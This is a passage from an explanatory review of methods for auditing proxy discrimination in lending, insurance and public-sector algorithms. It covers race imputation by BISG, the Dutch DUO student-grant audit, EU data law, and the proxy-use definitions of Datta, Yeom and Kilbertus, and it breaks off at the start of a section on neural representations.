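All 34 insurers failed, but this result depends on the tolerance. Huang and Hooker required companies to meet both the 5% margin and a looser limit that allows prices in minority areas to be between 80% and 125% of prices elsewhere. Under the looser limit alone, based on their confidence intervals, 17 insurers would pass, nine would fail and eight would have too little information for a verdict.

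The two Illinois tests are not independent evidence, because the regression that measures an insurer's price gap also supplies φ′ and κ for the coefficient-shift test, and κ is the price gap. All the insurers gave quotes for the same ZIP codes, so δ is the same for each, and each shift is the price gap (on a logarithmic scale) multiplied by about 0.09. The 10% rule then divides the shift by the insurer's original coefficient on losses, which can produce odd results. Huang and Hooker flagged USAA Casualty, whose gap was $35, but not Metropolitan Group, whose gap was $120, because USAA Casualty's prices followed the state's measure of losses less closely.

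The data also describe ZIP codes rather than individual customers, so they can show that an insurer charges more in minority neighbourhoods, but not how it treats Black and white customers in the same ZIP code. The loss figures, from 2012 to 2014, predate the quotes and combine all insurers, so they may not match the risks that a particular company faces. The insurance industry made a similar objection to ProPublica's original analysis. Other legitimate factors could explain part of the gaps. Huang and Hooker present the results as an illustration of their method, not a definitive audit of any insurer.

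### Ordinary redlining can pass

In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) objects that Prince and Schwarcz's definition misses a familiar kind of proxy. A bank's algorithm, trained without data on race, uses ZIP codes to predict repayment and excludes a disproportionate number of Black and Latino borrowers. ZIP code is related to wealth and income as well as race, so it would still predict repayment among people of the same race. On Hellman's reading, the definition therefore doesn't count ZIP code as a proxy for race, although many people would.

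In the district example, if only the district matters, the Northern lender's input passes the within-group test perfectly despite the wide gap in its approval rates, because Southerners in both groups default more often.

Part of the disagreement is about wording. Hellman takes the definition to require that an input predict the outcome only through the group, but Prince and Schwarcz wrote "at least in part". Under their wording, Hellman's ZIP code would be a proxy if even a little of its predictive power came through race, but so would the credit scores in the FTC's study and probably most useful inputs that differ between groups. In practice, people require more. Upstart looks for inputs whose predictive power comes "mostly" from the group, and Huang and Hooker require a shift of 10%. The definition includes no threshold, and the Northern lender would pass under even the strictest one when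 only the district matters.

Prince and Schwarcz count deliberate redlining as proxy discrimination because the district is useful to the lender as a way to exclude people. But the regression has no information about motive, so it can't identify such a lender.

Prince and Schwarcz can accept some of this. They treat proxy discrimination as one kind of disparate impact, so a practice that falls outside their definition may still be unlawful if the lender can't justify it. In Hellman's example, the bank would argue in its defense that ZIP code predicts repayment. Hellman thinks no statistical relationship can settle what counts as a proxy without an account of what makes discrimination wrong.

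## Running the test when group membership is not recorded

The tests described so far need a record of each person's group, which many organisations don't have. US lenders must record race and ethnicity for mortgages but generally may not collect them for other credit, as Xin, Hooker and Huang explain in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*. Without this record, an auditor can estimate each person's group, ask a sample of people, or find another organisation that already has the data.

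### Estimating race from a name and an address

The usual American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which comes from research on racial disparities in health care.

1. Look up the person's surname in census tables to find what share of people with that name belong to each group.
2. For each group, find what share of all its members live in the person's area.
3. Multiply the two shares for each group.
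4. Divide each product by the sum of the products, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

This is Bayes' rule. With s for the surname, a for the area and g for the group, the formula is

P(g | s, a) = P(g | s) × P(a | g) / Σ P(h | s) × P(a | h)

where the sum runs over every group h.

In an invented example, 70% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 30% to group B. A person with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 0.05% of all members of A and 0.4% of all members of B. The products are 0.7 × 0.0005 = 0.00035 for A and 0.3 × 0.004 = 0.0012 for B. The probability that the person belongs to B is therefore 0.0012/(0.00035 + 0.0012), or 77%, up from 30% based on the surname alone.

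The auditor can keep the 77% as a weight or label the person "B". A variant called BIFSG also multiplies by the share of each group that has the person's first name. Both versions assume that, within a group, surname is unrelated to where people live. This isn't quite true, since relatives who share a surname often live near each other.

BISG works only because names and addresses are proxies for race. If an auditor can label a lender's customers accurately with BISG, the lender could do the same using the names and addresses in its own files.

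The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used imputed race in a series of car-loan cases. In the first, in 2013, the bureau and the Justice Department ordered Ally Bank to pay $80 million. Republican staff of a House committee called the bureau's work "junk science".

### What wrong labels do to the tests

Random errors in group labels make proxies look weaker. In the two-lender example, group B makes up 80% of the South and 20% of the North. If 10% of each group get the wrong label, B appears to make up 74% of the South and 26% of the North. The balanced error of the best guess from the district rises from 0.20 to 0.26. A region that contained only group members would appear to be 90% group members, below the 95% threshold in Sharma's test.

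To study the effect on regressions, Xin and colleagues used the records of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the voter file includes self-reported race. They matched each voter to the average monthly car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age and sex in the same ZIP code. They then imputed each voter's race with BIFSG and compared the results with those from self-reported race.

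The imputed label was correct for 81% of voters. Of the people labelled Black, 73.9% reported being Black, and the study gives this figure as its accuracy for Black voters. According to the study's counts, the method labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black, and 32% as white.

In a regression without other inputs, the coefficient for a label is a mixture of the true effects of everyone who received it:

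coefficient for label j = Σ (share of people labelled j who belong to group k) × (true effect of group k)

On average, Black voters faced premiums $2.66 a month higher than white voters did. But 22% of the people labelled Black were white, which helps bring the average for that label down to $2.08 above the true white average. About 11% of the people labelled white were Black, which helps raise the average for that label by $0.37. These labelling errors alone would shrink the measured gap to $1.71.

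The regression on actual premiums gave a different answer. These are the gaps from white voters, in dollars a month:

| Group | Self-reported race | Expected from mixing alone | Imputed race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

The imputed labels exaggerated the gap for Black voters. Even after controls for age, sex and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment, the gap was still 31% larger than the one measured with self-reported race ($2.27 instead of $1.74). For the other groups, the two measurements were within about 5% of each other.

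The mixing calculation assumes that mislabeled people face the same premiums as the rest of their group, but the method tends to assign people to whichever group predominates where they live. Black voters whom it labels white tend to live in whiter ZIP codes and face the premiums charged there. Xin and colleagues found that for every 100 Black residents a ZIP code had beyond its proportional share, the method's count of Black residents rose by about 122. Adjusting for income, poverty and unemployment reduced this excess from 22 to 18. The remaining errors correlated with the part of the premiums that race didn't explain.

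This dataset is an extreme case because its premiums vary only with ZIP code, age and sex, so the address strongly affects both the price and the label. But the direction of the error also varies in other data. Some earlier mortgage studies found that BISG overstated racial disparities, and other lending studies found that it understated them, so an auditor can't correct for the error by always adjusting the estimate upwards.

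### When the auditor imputes the group from the input under test

The problem is worst when the auditor tests the address itself. In the two-lender example, an auditor who knows only the district would label everyone in the North "A" and everyone in the South "B". The district would then predict the label with a balanced error of 0 instead of 0.20.

Within-group tests fail too, because everyone with the same label lives in the same district. Upstart's test would treat the district as a pure proxy, even if default depended only on the district and not on the group. Adding surnames reduces the problem, but an auditor who tests ZIP codes with BISG labels is still partly comparing the ZIP code with itself. Huang and Hooker, whose Illinois audit classified people by ZIP code, correct errors in standard errors and add that label errors can occur alongside them.

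Weighting people by these probabilities sometimes helps. Each Northerner then counts as 0.8 of a member of A and 0.2 of a member of B. The table compares the Northern lender with an openly prejudiced one that approves every member of A and no one else.

| Lender | True gap in approval rates | Gap using labels | Gap using weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves only the North | 60 points | 100 points | 60 points |
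| Approves only members of A | 100 points | 60 points | 36 points |

The labels put the two lenders in the wrong order. The weights give exactly the right gap for the Northern lender. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022) describes the result that this illustrates, by Chen and colleagues, that correct probabilities give an unbiased estimate of the gap if they use the same inputs as the decision. The prejudiced lender uses information that the district doesn't contain, so the weights miss most of the discrimination.

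A model can satisfy demographic parity for the imputed groups while violating it for the true ones. Suppose a lender with extra data, such as shopping records, approves 250 people in each district. In the North, all 250 belong to A. In the South, 100 belong to A and 150 to B. Whether the auditor uses labels or weights, both groups appear to have an approval rate of 50%, but the true rates are 70% for A and 30% for B.

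Developers have the same problem when they use estimated group membership to correct a model. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports that such corrections "generally fail to achieve fairness". In the paper's illustration, the gap between predictions for the true groups remained after the correction.

Diana and colleagues show that for parity to carry over to the true groups, the estimate must be right on average among the people approved by each model under consideration, though it can be wrong about individuals. The estimate based on district in the example above fails this condition because it puts 250 of the 500 approved applicants in A, when 350 belong to it. For equal error rates, the estimate must instead be right on average among the people each model misclassifies. Training the estimate still requires data that include the true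 groups.

### Surveys and small labelled samples

One way to get true labels is to ask people. Meta, which owns Facebook, settled a US government lawsuit in 2022 by agreeing to measure and reduce racial disparities in its advertising. It used a version of BISG to estimate users' race, and also began working with the polling company YouGov to ask users their race outside its own platform. Encryption lets the companies calculate results without Meta seeing individual answers. The weakness of asking is that people who answer may differ from those who don't.

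An organisation can also match part of its data to a public record. Researchers studying US tax audits matched some taxpayers to voter files that record race, and used BISG for the rest. Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features*, show how a small matched sample can put limits on the true gap. They compare the weighted estimate with the slope from a regression of decisions on the estimated probabilities:

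weighted estimate = true gap − C₁ / variance of group membership

regression estimate = true gap + C₂ / variance of the probabilities

C₁ measures how far decisions favour actual members of A among people with the same estimated probability. C₂ measures how far they favour people with a higher estimated probability among members of the same group. The small sample is used to check the signs of C₁ and C₂. If both are positive, the true gap lies between the two estimates.

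For the prejudiced lender, the estimates are 36 and 100 points, and the true gap is 100. For the Northern lender, they are 60 and 167 points, but a gap cannot exceed 100 points, so the upper limit is useless. The method fails altogether if a lender favours the North but favours members of B within each district, because C₁ is then negative and C₂ is positive, which makes both estimates too high.

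In tests on voter and COMPAS data, Elzayn and colleagues got ranges up to 5.5 times narrower than those from an earlier method that used no true labels. They assume the labelled people come from the same population as everyone else, which may not hold for registered voters and taxpayers.

### The Dutch student-grant audit

In some countries, official records already contain the missing information. From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch student-finance agency, DUO, used an algorithm to help find students who falsely claimed a grant for living away from their parents. The algorithm gave more than 350,000 students a score from 0 to 180 based on their type of education, age, and distance from their parents' address. A score of 60 or more counted as high risk. Staff used the risk categories to help choose whom to investigate.

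In June 2023, journalists reported that over 95% of students appealing against DUO's decisions had a migration background. Because of EU privacy law, DUO doesn't record students' origins in these checks. It commissioned an audit from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, and asked the national statistics office to supply the missing data.

DUO sent the office each student's citizen number, the three inputs, the risk category and the results of any investigation or appeal. The office linked these records to countries of birth and origin, then returned only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. The totals covered more than 300,000 students between 2014 and 2022. The auditors never saw an individual student's origin, but they could learn a lot about the scores because students with the same education, age band and distance got the same score.

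Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* concludes that the risk profile was biased against students with a non-European migration background, meaning students who were born outside Europe or had a parent who was. These students were over-represented in vocational education and among those living near their parents, and both characteristics raised the score. Age could partly offset these two inputs, because the algorithm gave younger students higher scores and students aged 23 or over were more likely to have a non-European background.

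Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, later tried to find the disadvantaged students without using data on origin. Their method repeatedly divides students into clusters by the three inputs, looking for large differences in how often the algorithm rates them high risk. They used the official totals only afterwards, to estimate the background of each cluster. These are the results for 2014:

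| Cluster | Students | Rated high risk | Non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

By these figures, about 35% of students with a non-European background were in the highest-risk cluster, compared with 12% of other students. The clusters alone would not have shown this, because any algorithm that scores people on three inputs will rate some combinations higher than others, whether or not the inputs are related to origin. Holstege and colleagues therefore describe their method as a starting point for human experts.

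According to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024), the official data also showed that inspectors visited low-risk students of non-European descent more often than other low-risk students. The algorithm's inputs couldn't explain this disparity. Earlier investigations had relied on surnames and estimates. Algorithm Audit found that staff's manual selection had reinforced the bias, and that over-inspection was the main reason DUO found more improper grants in this group. The government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million to compensate more than 10,000 students. A Dutch court ruled that evidence from the discriminatory checks was invalid.

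### What EU law allows

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and sex are not on the list, so testing whether other data act as proxies for them is legally easier.

The EU's AI Act originally made an exception only for providers of high-risk AI systems, who could process such data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with a broader one, Article 4a. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The exception now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. The processing must be strictly necessary, and all of these conditions apply:

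- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
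- Its records explain why it needed the data.

The extension to other systems and users is a permission and creates no duty to look for bias. Because of the ban on sharing, a lender can't rely on Article 4a to give its customers' ethnic data to an outside auditor. In the DUO audit, the data on origin stayed with the statistics office.

Imputing ethnicity doesn't avoid these rules. Papageorgiou (2024), in *Proxy Fairness under the European Data Protection Regulation and the AI Act*, argues that an inferred ethnicity is sensitive data even if it is wrong. Surnames and postcodes can also become sensitive when an organisation uses them to infer ethnicity. Some scholars would count only reliable inferences as sensitive. On that view, a high score on a predictability test would be evidence that the organisation's ordinary data need special protection.

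The rules may change again, because a separate proposed package of changes to data law would amend the GDPR itself. EU governments agreed their position on the package in October 2026 (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*).

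## Testing whether a model uses the group information

An auditor who shows that the inputs reveal the group has learned nothing about the model, even if the group labels are perfect. The Northern lender and the odd-number lender have data with the same proxy capacity and differ only in proxy use. Weerts and colleagues, who use this distinction in an argument about European law, give the example of face photographs. A modern algorithm could probably predict skin colour from them, but a face recognition system trained on the same photographs doesn't necessarily use skin colour to anyone's disadvantage.

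### What "use" can mean

Tschantz breaks the idea of proxy discrimination into seven relationships between an input, the protected attribute and the model's output. The table applies them to the district in the two-lender example.

| Relationship | Question | Northern lender | Odd-number lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Can the district recreate the group? | Yes | Yes |
| Proxy use | Does the district help bring about the decision? | Yes | No |
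| Target unused | Does the lender leave out the group itself? | Yes | Yes |
| Bottom-line impact | Do decisions end up associated with the group? | Yes | No |
| Consequential use | Does using the district cause that association? | Yes | No |
| Capacity-induced use | Does the lender use the district because it reveals the group? | Depends on its reasons | No |
| Substitution | Does the lender use the district because it can't use the group? | Depends on its reasons | No |

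Tschantz finds no combination of these conditions that is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination. The term fits better as more of them hold, and as they hold more strongly. Strength matters because some learning methods give a little weight to almost any input associated with the outcome, so an auditor who counts any weight as use will find that these models use nearly all such inputs.

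Questions about why a model uses an input are the hardest to test. Capacity-induced use is Tschantz's name for what Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination. An auditor could test for it by retraining the model on data in which the input no longer reveals the group, but there is no standard way to remove the link between the two from a dataset. Auditors usually test for substitution with the coefficient-shift test, which can mislead when inputs overlap. If two inputs are exact copies, ridge regression, a common method that discourages large coefficients, gives each half the weight. Adding either one to the model therefore halves the other's coefficient, and the auditor will conclude that whichever input came first is a proxy for the second.

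### Four banks

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method for detecting whether a model uses group information. The method is to break the model into its intermediate computations and look for one that is strongly associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. An intermediate computation might be a condition in a decision tree, such as whether the postcode is on a particular list.

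They motivate the method with four imaginary banks. Postcodes w1 and w2 are mostly white, and b1 and b2 are mostly Black. The banks also know each applicant's level of interest in a loan, which is unrelated to race. To put numbers on the example, suppose the postcodes are completely segregated and equally populated, and half of each group has high interest.

| Bank | Approves | Computation to examine | Association with race | Influence | White and Black approval rates |
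|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | White applicants | Recorded race | 1 | 0.5 | 100% and 0% |
| Inferred use | w1 and w2 | Is the postcode w1 or w2? | 1 | 0.5 | 100% and 0% |
| No use | w1 and b1 | Is the postcode w1 or b1? | 0 | 0.5 | 50% and 50% |
| Masked use | High interest in w1 and w2, low interest in b1 and b2 | Is the postcode w1 or w2? | 1 | 0.5 | 50% and 50% |

The masked bank hides its discrimination by offering loans to Black applicants who are unlikely to take them. To make the approval rates match, it must also turn away some white applicants, who are assumed in the table to be those with little interest in a loan. Black applicants who want a loan never get one, but comparing approval rates does not reveal this.

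The bank that does not use the group information has the same approval rates and the same file as the masked bank, but it asks a different question about the postcode. The masked bank's question divides applicants exactly by race, while the other bank's question divides them in a way unrelated to race.

### Why the association must run both ways

Datta and colleagues call a computation a perfect proxy if its result and the protected attribute each determine the other. Most measures of capacity, including Feldman and colleagues' test, check only whether the inputs predict the group.

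The stricter requirement avoids flagging the bank that doesn't use information about race. Its applicants' postcodes predict race perfectly, so any use of postcodes would count as proxy use under a one-way definition. But race doesn't predict which of two postcodes someone lives in, so the postcode as a whole isn't a perfect proxy. Datta and colleagues argue that enough inputs together can predict almost any protected attribute, so a ban on one-way associations would rule out most machine learning models.

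The requirement also narrows the search to the part of an input that acts as a proxy. If only the last digit of a postcode reveals race, that digit is the proxy, and a model that uses only the other digits does not use a proxy for race.

Real proxies are rarely perfect, so Datta and colleagues also give an approximate definition with two thresholds. They measure association between a computation's result X and the protected attribute Z as

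d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z)

where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The first term in the brackets is the uncertainty about the result that remains once you know the group, and the second is the uncertainty about the group that remains once you know the result. The measure is 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 if the two are independent.

The influence of a computation inside a model is measured by running the model on one random person but replacing that computation's result with the result from another person. The influence is the share of these swaps that change the model's output. A model has (ε, δ)-proxy use if some computation inside it has an association of at least ε with the protected attribute and an influence of at least δ.

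The definition distinguishes the two lenders. The Northern lender's question about the district has an association of 0.16 and an influence of 0.5. The odd-number lender's question about the house number has the same influence but an association of 0. Knowing the district lets anyone guess the group correctly 80% of the time, even though its association is only 0.16, so small values on this scale can matter.

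Relaxing the definition weakens the protection for the bank that makes no use of the group information. Inputs also count as intermediate computations, and the bank's four-valued postcode has an association of 0.5 with race, so any threshold up to 0.5 would flag it. With 1,000 postcodes for each race, the association would fall to about 0.09.

Two-way association also misses proxies that affect few people. Membership in the women's alumni group has an association of only about 0.01 with sex, because most women aren't members. A hiring model that marked down every member would therefore probably pass the test.

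### Why the method reads the code

It would be simpler to define use by what a model does, without looking at how someone wrote it. Datta and colleagues prove that no such definition can satisfy four reasonable requirements:

- A model that is influenced by the protected attribute as an input uses it.
- Replacing an input with a perfect prediction of it from the other inputs doesn't remove proxy use.
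- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are independent of the protected attribute doesn't use it.

A small example shows the conflict. A program receives an applicant's race and a second input that always matches it, and approves the applicant only if the two differ. Changing the race alone would change the decision, so the program uses race. If the race is replaced with a prediction from the second input, the program compares the second input with itself and rejects everyone. By the second requirement, it still uses race. But coin tosses could now replace its inputs without changing any decision, so by the last two requirements it doesn't use race.

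Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by looking for proxies in the program's code, so two programs that make identical decisions can get different verdicts. A developer who wants to hide a proxy can also rewrite the code so that no single expression reveals it, and Datta and colleagues say their method isn't designed to catch developers who do this.

### Searching a model for proxies

The search works as follows.

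1. List every expression in the model's code, including conditions and whole branches of a decision tree.
2. Calculate each expression's result for the people in a dataset that records their group, and measure its association with the group.
3. Measure its influence by swapping results between random pairs of people.
4. Report every expression that exceeds both thresholds.

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017), a companion paper that applies the same method to secrets such as pregnancy, proves that the search finds every case that meets the paper's definition. The search also found violations that the researchers had planted in real data. The guarantee doesn't cover cases outside the definition, so if a model contains many different weak proxies that together have a large effect, the search may report none of them. The software handles decision trees,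 random forests, linear models and rule lists. Neural networks have far too many expressions to search this way, so researchers use probes to look for group information in them.

The discrimination paper reports three experiments, all on decision trees. In the first, an imaginary bank deletes sex from the Adult income data and uses the remaining inputs to decide on loans. The tree's first condition tests a person's place in the household, which is the strongest proxy for sex in these data. The condition is also influential, so the tree uses a proxy for the deleted column.

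The second used the promotion rules from the *Ricci* case. The association between race and outcome was 0.044 for the whole procedure, but 0.051 and 0.060 for the separate branches for lieutenants and captains. Datta and colleagues see this as a disparity that does not show in the overall figures. It is modest, since the numbers are close together and come from only 118 firefighters.

The third used Japanese credit data on 125 people. The data come with an expert's lending rules, including one that rejects unemployed, unmarried women and is acknowledged as discriminatory in a code comment. The researchers removed sex from the data and trained a decision tree, whose output had an association of only 0.005 with sex. The tree's first condition, whether the applicant was jobless, had an association of 0.020 with sex. The search therefore found the most likely source of a sex difference, but a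 lender has an obvious reason to ask about employment.

### What people still have to decide

The joblessness example shows why Datta and colleagues don't treat every proxy use as discrimination. Their full definition adds a "normative judgment oracle", a stand-in for the experts who decide whether a particular use is acceptable. These experts judge a specific expression found by the search. If they reject it, a repair program replaces that expression, or one close to it in the code, with a constant, choosing the change that reduces accuracy the least.

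Tschantz's examples show how much this leaves for the experts to decide. A gym has separate locker rooms for men and women, and a model predicts which exit each person will want to be picked up at. The locker room is a perfect two-way proxy for sex and strongly influences the prediction, so the model meets the definition. But the model uses the locker room because of its location. Similarly, the gene variant that causes sickle cell anaemia is associated with race, but a doctor who tests for it to predict the disease isn't using it as a stand-in for race. Meeting the definition shows that a model uses something associated with the group, but doesn't show why.

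### Proxies in linear models

A linear model adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a coefficient, so there is no natural place to divide it. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, therefore consider every way of taking part of the sum. If the model is

Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ

then a component is

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ

where each α is between 0 and 1. An α of 0 leaves an input out, 1 includes it fully, and 0.5 includes half of it.

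The fractions matter because a partial sum can reveal the group better than any whole term. Suppose X₁ is the group, coded 0 or 1, plus random noise, and X₂ is the same noise with its sign reversed. If the model is X₁ + 2X₂, adding all of the first term to half of the second cancels the noise and leaves the group.

Yeom and colleagues measure a component's association with the group by the squared correlation between them, and its influence by its variance divided by the variance of the model's output. They then search for the most influential component whose association exceeds a threshold. This problem can be hard to solve exactly, so they also offer an approximation, which took less than a second on their data. The approximation overestimates influence, so it can raise false alarms, but a model that passes has no proxies above the chosen thresholds.

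The auditor can also exempt one input that the model has a good reason to use. A proxy is then acceptable if it stops being a proxy once the auditor removes that input, and if it isn't much more strongly associated with the group than the input alone is.

Yeom and colleagues tried this on the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago's police used to score people's risk of being involved in a shooting. The list's creator had said that the model avoided inputs that could lead to discrimination. They didn't have access to the model, so they trained a linear model on the same eight inputs to imitate the scores of 290,085 people. Their model explained about 80% of the variation in the scores.

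| Minimum association with race | Influence of the strongest component found |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 0.02 | 0.23 |
| 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.07 | 0.00 |

So only components with very weak links to race had much influence. Gang membership was the input most closely associated with race, and once the researchers exempted it, every remaining component had an association below 0.033. This supports the creator's claim, though a proxy could exist in the 20% of variation that the imitation didn't capture.

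One model was trained to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 inputs, none of which directly measured race. The strongest single input had an association of 0.73 with a community's racial composition. A component built from 58 inputs reached 0.85 and had an influence of 0.34 on the model's predictions, so checking inputs one by one would have missed the strongest proxy.

Another component had an association of 0.40 and an influence of 14.5, so it varied 14.5 times as much as the model's output. Other parts of the sum cancelled most of this variation. It is debatable whether a model "uses" a quantity that it mostly cancels. When many inputs overlap, a regression can give some of them large positive coefficients and others large negative ones with little effect on its predictions, so part of the 14.5 may reflect how the regression happened to divide the weight among them.

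Yeom and colleagues advise against setting either threshold much above 0.05, which for association corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.22. By that standard, the Chicago imitation passes and the crime model fails badly.

### The causal definition

*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) defines use by what would happen if someone changed the proxy in the world, rather than in the model's input file. Weerts and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that screens applicants for a software job. It gives almost no weight to their university subject but a lot to their years of programming experience. Editing the subject on an application barely changes the score. But if the applicant had actually studied computer science, they would also have more programming experience, and therefore a much higher score.

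To predict such effects, an analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. In a lending version of Kilbertus and colleagues' main example, race has arrows to district and credit score. District also has an arrow to credit score, perhaps because some districts have worse banks. The lender calculates a rating from district and credit score, so both have arrows to the rating.

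Kilbertus and colleagues define a proxy as any variable that the protected attribute influences and that people choose to label as one. Here it is the district. A rating R is free of proxy discrimination if

P(R | do(district = North)) = P(R | do(district = South))

The "do" means that an experimenter assigns the district. In the graph, this removes the arrow from race to district but keeps the arrows leading out of district. The condition requires ratings to have the same distribution whichever district the experimenter assigns.

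In a linear model the condition is easy to work out. Let P be the district (0 for North and 1 for South), A the race and X the credit score:

X = aA + βP + noise

R = λ₁P + λ₂X

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

R = (λ₁ + λ₂β)P + λ₂(aA + noise)

The district has no overall effect if λ₁ = −λ₂β. Suppose living in the South lowers a person's credit score by 20 points, and the lender's rating rises by one point for each point of credit score. To cancel this effect, the lender must add 20 points to the rating of everyone in the South. Deleting the district from the inputs wouldn't be enough, because living in the South would still lower the credit score by 20 points.

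Under this definition, cancelling the effect of a proxy removes the discrimination, whereas Datta and colleagues' masked bank still counts as discriminating even if its approval rates balance. The definition also allows race to affect the rating through its direct arrow to credit score. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the benevolent viewpoint, which accepts any influence of the protected attribute unless it passes through a proxy. The opposite, skeptic viewpoint treats every path from the protected attribute to the decision as suspect unless it passes through a "resolving variable" that people accept as legitimate. They apply this to admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men overall, but a slightly higher one after adjusting for the department they applied to. If choice of department is a resolving variable, the overall gap isn't evidence of discrimination.

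### What the data cannot settle

The causal definition depends on the graph, and we usually can't tell from data alone which graph is right. Suppose credit scores are 20 points lower in the South within each racial group. This could be because living there lowers people's scores, or because people with low scores can't get a mortgage in the North. Both explanations can fit the same data, but they require different ratings. Under the first explanation, the lender has to add 20 points for Southerners. Under the second, moving someone wouldn't change their score, so the lender should give the district no weight.

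Kilbertus and colleagues prove a similar result for the skeptic viewpoint. Even if everyone agrees on which variables are resolving, no criterion based only on the joint distribution of the data can always determine whether a predictor discriminates. An analyst has to justify the arrows in the causal graph on other grounds, such as experiments or knowledge of how the housing market works.

Tschantz objects that a proxy need not be an effect of the attribute it stands for. An employer that wants to avoid workers with high medical costs might require everyone to be willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both this willingness and low medical costs, and neither causes the other. The requirement would still work as a proxy, but it falls outside Kilbertus and colleagues' definition.

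### Inferring race or modelling risk better

When a lender switches to machine learning and the gap between groups changes, the new model may have inferred who belongs to which group. It may also have captured a real pattern that the old model was too simple to represent. Fuster and colleagues call the first explanation triangulation and the second flexibility.

Making a model more flexible can affect groups differently even if the model doesn't use group information. Suppose people who work 40 hours a week default 10% of the time, and people who work 20 or 60 hours default 20% of the time, whatever their group. Half of group A works 40 hours, and the rest are split evenly between 20 and 60. In group B, which is the same size, 90% work 40 hours, 5% work 20, and 5% work 60. A straight line fitted to these data is flat and predicts 13% for everyone. A flexible model predicts an average of 15%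 for A and 11% for B. Adding group membership would not improve its predictions, because default risk depends only on hours worked.

An analyst can put an upper bound on how much triangulation explains by adding the group to the simple model's inputs. In this example, the simple model would then predict 15% for A and 11% for B. This change achieves about a fifth of the flexible model's reduction in squared error, so inferring the group can account for at most about a fifth of the gain in accuracy. But it also reproduces the whole gap in average predictions, so the analyst can't use that gap to tell the explanations apart.

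Fuster and colleagues compared traditional and machine learning predictions of default in US mortgage data and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from the new technology. According to their summary on VoxEU, an economics site, the main source of the unequal effects was flexibility, not triangulation. The unequal effects appeared in the interest rates of borrowers who received mortgages. In decisions about whether to grant a mortgage, machine learning benefited disadvantaged groups.

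If this is right, preventing the new models from inferring race would leave most of the unequal effects in place. But the comparison measures only the change from the traditional model to the new ones, so any use of proxies for race in the traditional model would be part of the baseline and wouldn't count as triangulation by the new models.

### What access each method needs

| Method | What the auditor needs |
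|---|---|
| Predictability test | Inputs and group labels |
| Changing one input | Permission to query the model |
| Datta and colleagues | The model's code, inputs, group labels and an honest developer |
| Yeom and colleagues | The model's coefficients, inputs and group labels |
| Kilbertus and colleagues | The model and a defensible causal graph |
| Fuster and colleagues | Inputs, outcomes and group labels, but no lender's model |

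An outside auditor can often only query the model. To test a single input, Weerts and colleagues recommend changing its value in a person's record and checking whether the score or decision changes. If the model has many inputs, the auditor may be tempted to use feature attributions instead to look for inputs that both influence the model and predict the group well.

That shortcut would wrongly flag the bank in the no-use example, because its postcodes are influential and predict race perfectly. It could also clear a lender that discriminates through a combination of inputs. Suppose the district and the house number reveal the group only when combined, as in the variation on the two-district example, and the lender approves only members of A. Both inputs are influential, but an auditor who checks them separately will find no link to the group. Datta and colleagues' search would catch this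 lender, because the result of the whole calculation matches the group exactly.

Attributions are even harder to interpret for images. A saliency map highlights the pixels where a small change would most affect a model's output. Weerts and colleagues point out that a highlighted face doesn't show whether the model is responding to skin colour or to something else about the face. To find out, an auditor would need pictures that differ only in skin colour. Written applications can be easier to test, since an auditor can remove the word "women's" from a CV and see whether the score goes up.

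## Reading group membership from a model's internal representations

X-rays and written notes have no columns that an auditor could remove as suspicious or test one at a time. Auditors instead test the numbers that a neural network computes from the image or text. A network processes its input in layers. The second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, which the last layer turns into a prediction. DenseNet-121, a network used in several medical studies, represents each image with 1,024 numbers.

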